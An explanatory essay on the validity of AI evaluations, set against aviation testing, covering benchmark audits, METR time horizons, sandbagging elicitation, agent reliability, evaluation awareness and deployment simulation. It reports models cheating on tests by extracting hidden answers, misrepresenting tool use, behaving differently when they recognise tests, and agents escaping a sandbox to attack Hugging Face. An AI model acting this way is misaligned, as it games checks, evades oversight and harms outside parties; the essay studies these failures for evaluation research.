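Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property, or construct, it is supposed to measure.

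A test can be repeatable and precise without being valid. Suppose an employer judges applicants' honesty by the strength of their handshake. Her meter gives the same reading each time, so the test is repeatable, and after 10,000 handshakes she knows the average grip very precisely. She still knows nothing about the applicants' honesty, and another million handshakes would only make her estimate of the average grip more precise.

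Researchers may assess a test's validity by asking whether it covers every important part of the construct (content validity), whether it resembles the real setting (ecological validity), or whether its scores predict later performance (predictive validity). The comparison with aviation depends mostly on predictive validity.

### From a test result to a prediction

A fatigue test predicts well partly because engineers have a physical theory of what its result means. In the simplest version, they repeatedly stretch metal samples and record how many cycles break them at each stress level. If a sample lasts N cycles at one level, they assume that each cycle at that level uses up 1/N of the metal's life, and they expect the metal to fail when the fractions add up to one.

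Suppose that a piece of fuselage skin lasts 200,000 cycles at the stress of pressurising the cabin and two million at the stress of a typical gust. A flight with one pressurisation and ten gusts uses up

1/200,000 + 10/2,000,000 = 1/100,000

of its life, so the skin should last 100,000 flights. If an airline moves the aircraft to a rougher route with 30 gusts per flight, an engineer can work out that the skin will last only 50,000, although she has never tested it on that route. The rule is crude, and real metal also corrodes, as it did on the Aloha 737. Engineers therefore add generous margins and test whole airframes as well. But when a prediction fails, they can look for the assumption that was wrong.

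Benchmark scores are not usually used to calculate failure rates. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a set of programming problems, and a hospital wants to know how often the model would break its appointment system. No accepted formula combines the 80 percent with facts about the hospital's software to give a failure rate. The hospital can only assume that its work resembles the benchmark, and if its software is older or messier, nobody can tell it how much to adjust the score.

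### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on validity. For the study, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

About 78 percent of the papers defined the property they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested definitions because they measured properties like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

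Some flaws in AI evaluations are easy to miss. Many developers test mathematical ability with questions from AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger ones. GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data.

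The review's percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes tests that companies release without peer review, including many tests for dangerous capabilities.

One way to check validity is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the latent factor model, which in its simplest form treats a model's score on benchmark j as

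sⱼ = λⱼθ + eⱼ.

Here θ is the underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark score depends on it, and eⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark. If scores on several mathematics tests rise and fall together, and follow scores on French tests less closely, the mathematics tests probably share something specific to mathematics. But they could also share a flaw. If the answers to all of them are on the internet, the common factor may partly be memorization of those answers.

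### The audits of two coding benchmarks

Programming should be one of the easier abilities to test, since a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests the model has not seen. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

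In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 138 of 500 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). In most of the flawed problems, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

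The 59.4 percent figure covers only problems that OpenAI chose because its model had trouble with them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model lacking that knowledge could score at most about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

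Some models had inside knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Strict tests therefore lowered scores while memorization raised them, and readers could not tell from the published percentage how large each effect was.

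OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27 percent of the public set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34 percent). The tasks that the filter passed may include more broken ones.

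The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the same tasks. By the engineers' count, these models must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 14 percent of the benchmark. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, but the engineers listed this as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. In other cases, the models presumably guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out.

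These errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding evaluations when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release normally. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI needed five or more engineers per problem to find the errors, even though the problems had code to run and a known solution. Anyone auditing a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack or manipulate a voter will have less to check the test against.

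### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tries to give its scores a more meaningful unit than a percentage. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may work much faster than a person.

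In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

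The measured horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If METR counts cheating as success, it credits Sol with work Sol did not do. If METR excludes these attempts, it loses all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

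The intervals describe the uncertainty that remains after the tester picks a rule, so more data could narrow all three without bringing them together. The best rule depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know how much ordinary programming Sol can take over should not give it credit for stealing the answers, but finding the hidden code is a success if the test is whether Sol could break out of a restricted computer system.

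METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It drew this conclusion from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. This is reasonable, but the safety judgement did not rest on the measurement METR had set out to make. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

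The test suite was already close to its limit. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or longer. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Longer tasks would help with this, but they wouldn't answer the objection that the tasks are unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, no task involves dealing with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Models with longer horizons do complete harder software tasks, so Witkin goes too far if he means that the horizon measures nothing. His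 objection is stronger against people who take "12 hours" to mean that a model can do a day and a half of any office job.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to the suite, which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work, so the choice of tasks can determine whether the same models look close to automating AI research or far from it.

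### The problem of upper bounds

An aircraft certificate states that a design can do something safely in specified conditions. The manufacturer knows roughly how high, how fast and in what weather the aircraft will fly, and the operating limits keep pilots within that range. By contrast, a test for a dangerous capability in an AI model has to support the claim that no prompt, tool or training method available to a user would get the model to do the dangerous thing.

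A model's maximal ability is the highest score it could get with any testing method, but a tester only learns the highest score among the methods she has tried. Trying another method can raise that score but never lower it. Elicitation, the search for better methods, therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but the tester needs an upper bound to judge whether the model is safe.

Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, imagines testing a cooking assistant by asking how to get chips out of hot oil and how to take a cake out of the oven. The assistant at first answers both questions safely. When the user adds that he has no utensils, it tells him to use his fingers for the chips. When he adds that he also has no gloves, it gives a dangerous answer about the cake too. The measured risk has risen from zero to 100 percent, although the assistant is the same. Gal concludes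 that testers can never know the true risk, because a determined user can always keep looking for a worse prompt.

Readers of Apollo Research's 2024 post objected to the comparison with aircraft. One pointed out that a few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of an aircraft's operating conditions, but that a language model's conditions can't be described so simply. The reader suggested limiting models to certain settings and collecting evidence that they are safe there.

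Apollo Research replied that evaluations are also used to demonstrate dangers, and that better science would improve those demonstrations too. It expected people to treat results that showed no danger as evidence of safety whatever the testers said, especially when a release depended on the results, so testers needed to find out how far the results supported that conclusion. It also defended the comparison with aviation. An aircraft test might show that a wing material breaks on average once in ten million miles within a certain temperature range, and Apollo argued that researchers could try to make similar statements about AI, even if the tests had to be more complicated.

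The point about clean results is a good reason to study upper bounds, but it doesn't show that anyone can establish them. The wing example partly supports the objection, because the statement holds only "within a certain temperature range", and a similar statement about a language model would need an equivalent range.

Apollo Research suggested in a post that testers could report how much computation it took to elicit a behaviour with the best known methods. They would then claim that a search of a certain size failed to make a model design a weapon, rather than that nobody can make it do so. This is closer to an aircraft certificate because it states the conditions. The assurance would still fail if someone invented a much more efficient method, which happens in AI far more often than aircraft encounter new kinds of weather.

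### Further training as a form of elicitation

Another reader replied that Apollo Research had overstated the problem. Most of its examples concerned prompts, but testers can also train a model further on questions like those in the test. The reader expected the exact wording of a prompt to matter much less after a moderate amount of this training. If so, the gap between a model's measured and maximum ability would shrink. However, outside testers who can only send prompts to a company's model could not use this method.

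To study how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. They often use a password-locked model, trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The tester tries to recover the ability without the password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in eleven such models, one way of adjusting internal activations recovered as much of the ability as further training did. The agreement between two quite different methods is some reason to trust their estimates.

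A later experiment had less encouraging results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on four versions of the Mistral model. Two had password locks, and researchers had suppressed the ability of the other two in a different way, known as circuit breaking. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

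| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Further training of the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The new method, which changes selected parts | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

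On the password-locked models, further training did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt, but on one circuit-broken model it did more than twice as well. A tester who used only one of these methods would have underestimated what some of the models could do. The results of further training also varied a lot on the same model, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs on the first model.

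The best policy for now is to try several methods and take the highest score. Testers can also measure how often their methods recover abilities they know a model has, but that rate may not carry over to real models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that further training worked well, but warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. The study had only ten test models and one team of testers, so it could not offer any statistical guarantee.

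### Capability and reliability

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That success rate is far too low to certify an autopilot, but it could be high enough to make a model useful to an attacker.

Suppose that an agent completes a task on 80 percent of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is

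1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97 percent,

while the probability that it succeeds all five times is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

The first figure matters most to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can usually try again, while the second matters more to a customer who depends on the agent every day. An average score of 80 percent gives neither figure directly, since it could also come from an agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the rest.

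Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure reliability separately from average success. The study first appeared in February 2026. Its authors, all at Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge reliability. They derived four dimensions from these industries and defined twelve measures for AI agents:

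| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults; changes in data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; telling successes from failures; the Brier score, which combines the two |
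| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

For the first measure of consistency, they run each task several times, find the share of successes p, and average

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does one that it always fails. An agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks therefore has a consistency of 1. If it instead solves every task on 80 percent of attempts, its consistency is 0.36, although its average success is the same.

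Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on an earlier run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a user reworded a request. Recent models were clearly better at matching their confidence to their success rates and at following rules. Their most common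 violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these measures too. An agent that is sure of a correct answer will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the τ-bench airline set. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the agents' confidence appeared better justified.

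The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. This follows aviation practice, but their test is far too small to detect such disasters. Even an agent that broke no rules in 26 independent tasks could have a violation rate of 11 percent. The violations were also judged by another AI model, and the researchers tried only one agent design on each benchmark.

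Consistency can also be a poor guide to safety. MCAS, the flight-control function behind the 737 MAX crashes, responded to the same false reading in the same way on both flights. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal. Their measures would come closer to predicting failure as well as a fatigue test does if agents with better scores failed less often when customers used them. Researchers could check this by tracking the same agents after release.

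## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Test scores can forecast an agent's failures only if the test cases come from the same distribution as real use and the agent behaves in a test as it would in an identical situation outside one. Every statistical bound on a failure rate depends on both assumptions. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a central assumption of benchmarking is that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use.

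The second assumption obviously holds for a wing, since metal bends the same way under a hydraulic jack as under a gust of equal force. Engineers can therefore concentrate on making the jack apply the loads that the wing will meet. Testers of language models have to worry about both assumptions.

One can write the failure rate in use as a sum. Suppose that kind i of situation makes up a share wᵢ of all use, and that the system fails in a fraction pᵢ of such cases. The overall rate is

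w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A forecast goes wrong if the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in real use, or if the system fails at a different rate in the test than in use on the same kind of case.

### The changing mix of uses

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to one in a million cooking questions and one in 10,000 questions about medicines. If 90 percent of the questions it receives are about cooking and the rest are about medicines, it gives about 11 dangerous answers per million questions. If the share about medicines grows to 30 percent, perhaps during a flu epidemic, it gives about 31. The failure rate nearly triples, although the model is the same. Statisticians call this kind of change in the mix of questions "distribution shift".

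A developer can learn a model's operational profile from its records only after people have used the model, and by then the profile may be changing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several of OpenAI's models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

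Uses that the tests leave out altogether cause more trouble. If a fraction ε of real use is unlike anything in the tests, and the tester knows nothing about how the model behaves there, she has to allow for the possibility that it always fails. A limit of p from the tests then becomes a limit of roughly

p + ε

for real use. Three million test conversations without a failure put p at one in a million, but if 1 percent of use is untested, the limit rises to about one in 100. To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, she would have to know that less than a billionth of use falls outside her tests. The worst case is unrealistic, since models often handle unfamiliar requests well, but she needs some evidence of how often they do before she can use that in the calculation.

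This problem is easier in aviation because a few variables describe most of an aircraft's conditions, as critics of Apollo Research's comparison pointed out. Engineers can test a part at −20 and −40 degrees and be fairly sure how it will behave at −30. If an airline moves its aircraft to a hotter region, they can work out what difference the heat will make. But a language model may refuse one request and comply with another that differs by a single word, so a tester can't assume that requests in between will get intermediate responses.

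If a random sample of real conversations contains no failures, it gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate for that mix of conversations. This zero-failure bound is the same whether the inputs vary in five ways or five million. The variables matter when the mix changes, because the tester then has to know which ones to adjust for.

The same critics suggested limiting models to certain settings. A delivery company might let a model answer only questions about parcels, test it on a large sample of them, and use a filter to block other requests. The company also has to know how well the filter works. Suppose that 1 percent of requests are unrelated to parcels and that the filter lets through one in 1,000 of these. About one request in 100,000 will reach the model from outside the tested range, and without further evidence the company can't claim a failure rate below that. This is probably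 good enough for a parcel service, but restricting a general-purpose assistant in the same way would remove much of what makes it valuable.

### Attackers

The weather an aircraft meets does not depend on where the aircraft is weak, but the prompts a model receives from an attacker do. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request in all but one of every 10,000 wordings. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. An attacker whose program tries 50,000 independent wordings has a probability of

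1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

of finding at least one that works, and can then keep using it. The average failure rate describes only the first person's experience.

The same problem affects the systems that companies use to detect misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after answering. On Claude Fable 5, it found 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It would therefore miss about 600 out of 10,000 such high-priority conversations. If the users it misses repeat what worked and others copy them, the detection rate will fall even if the system stays the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful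 activity, especially when users try to get around it.

Apollo Research's idea of reporting the size of an unsuccessful search also applies to safeguards. Safes, for example, are rated by how many minutes a skilled person with specified tools needs to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 makes a similar but looser claim when it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a safeguard bypass with the most serious consequences. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know how skilled the searchers were, how long they spent and what access they had.

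### Errors over long tasks

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and a small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole task. If each step goes wrong with probability r, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, this gives:

| Steps in the task | Probability of at least one error |
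|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% |

To complete 99.9 percent of its 500-step tasks without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 500,000 per step.

Real agents do not fit the formula exactly. Many notice their mistakes, and if an agent corrects nine errors out of ten before they do any damage, the chance of failure over 500 steps falls from 39.4 percent to about 4.9 percent. But errors can also cause further errors. An agent that opens the wrong folder at step 20 may spend the remaining 480 steps working carefully on the wrong files, in a situation its testers may not have thought to include. Testers therefore cannot rely on a per-step error rate instead of running whole tasks.

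Whole tasks are hard to reproduce because agents use tools, such as programs that search the web, edit files or send requests to other computers. According to Williams and colleagues, a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on or change things outside the conversation. Recreating all of this exactly may be infeasible. Running an unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

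OpenAI's researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. To check realism, they showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. After that, the model picked the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

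This is encouraging, but the realism came partly from a record of the original run. That record helps less when a new model approaches the task differently, which is also when the model's behaviour is hardest to predict.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right mix of cases can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently as a result. Evaluation awareness means only recognising the test, which most advanced models can do when asked.

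*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

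Li and colleagues also found that the models tended to rate real conversations as more realistic if a Claude model had written the answers. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the scores. This was enough to change the ranking of the models being tested, so the researchers corrected for it.

OpenAI's older tests were much easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

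Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. Suppose it also recognises 99.99 percent of tests, as GPT-5.2 did with one set of alignment evaluations. Testers would then see misbehaviour about once in ten million tests, while users would see it about once in 1,060 conversations. The tests would understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of more than 9,000, and running more tests of the same kind would only make testers more confident in the wrong figure.

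No experiment has shown a released model following such a rule. GPT-5.2 also had the advantage of a direct question and a finished transcript, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is in a test.

Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test by reading its written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that mentions of being evaluated had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also compare a model's reasoning in tests with its reasoning in real use. The developer of a model called Beam found similar rates of such remarks in both, except in its jailbreak tests. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

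Anthropic's newest figures come from inside the model. An investigator uses tools that partly interpret the model's internal activity, and another model gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models:

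| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, which came from written text. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43 percent could include cases where the model avoided serious misconduct because it recognised a test, as well as cases where its choices made no difference to safety. A reader therefore can't use the figure to correct the results of the other safety tests.

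### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Li and colleagues review experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with test awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. They define metagaming as reasoning about how one's training, testing or oversight works. In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 did this in 62 percent of one group of alignment tests and 76 percent of another, but in 0.12 percent of real conversations.

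Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models complied with requests in two settings and found a gap of more than 1 percent in only five. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that openly mentioning a test had only a limited effect on what models did. Most of this research used English, so it is unclear how far the findings hold in other languages.

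A 1 percent gap between behaviour in tests and in use is small for someone comparing two chatbots, but it is 10,000 times the limit for someone trying to show that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations. The reassuring studies make it less likely that tests give a completely false picture of most models, but they are not precise enough to show that a failure rate is very low.

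A model's recognition of a test can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way overstates the ability the test was meant to measure, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests.

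### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently in tests than in use. The company fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators had repeated the laboratory test many times, with consistent results.

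Volkswagen's case shows that consistent test results are poor evidence of behaviour in use if the product can identify the test. But the case is a misleading model for AI in some important ways. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the test, and an investigator with the code could find the part responsible. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the ability may be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

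The cars' software also only made them behave better in tests. A language model may do the same, but Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers who suspect that a model has recognised a test therefore don't know whether to adjust their estimate up or down.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly test a new model on conversations from real use.

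### Forecasts checked after release

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In June, OpenAI described a method that gives testers something more definite to check.

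Williams and colleagues' method, which they call deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove its answer at a chosen point, along with everything after it.
2. Have the new model write an answer in its place.
3. Use a grading model to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs.
4. After releasing the new model, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the two rates.

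The test cases come from real use, so they have few of the usual clues that they are tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the real ones.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the model's release. For earlier models, they made the forecasts in retrospect. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

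The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in real use was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation ran the model slightly differently from the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since dealt with what they suspect was the main cause.

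The researchers also compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past, which is how OpenAI normally tests its models. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Deployment simulation did not beat it overall. Williams and colleagues point out that their method did better for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours their method because it leaves out the cases where assuming no change worked best. A developer can't know before release which cases those will be. The old model's behaviour in use was a surprisingly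 good guide to the new model's, at least for a series of similar models from one company.

Deployment simulation is still useful for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that an automated search of the simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period, so the evidence for this use comes from a single case.

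OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled eight billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would still occur 40,000 times a week. Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to keep searching for rare and severe failures with other tests. Their method also predicts behaviour only for the mix of conversations in the sample. Some graders need to read the model's reasoning, which may become less legible in future models.

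Outside testers also can't see OpenAI's recent conversations. The researchers tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI expected these to differ from current use because people had volunteered to share them and because the ways people use AI have changed. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a modest loss of accuracy for conversations several years old, and outsiders could probably use them to spot large differences between models. The comparison covered only chat, so it does not show whether old records would be as useful for agents.

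### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. OpenAI was testing several models on a difficult set of cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

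The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out answers by cheating but expected the scorer to check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the scorer made no such check. Many agents therefore continued the attack for days when it could not have improved their scores.

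The agents reasoned at length about the test, and this led them to behave worse, which is almost the reverse of what Volkswagen's software did. Some recognised that they were going beyond their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during these tasks. Giving the model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The test therefore exaggerated the danger from the product that customers use, but a test of the product would have badly underestimated the danger inside OpenAI, where staff ran the models without those protections. A failure rate applies to a model in a particular setting, so testers need to measure it again when the setting changes.

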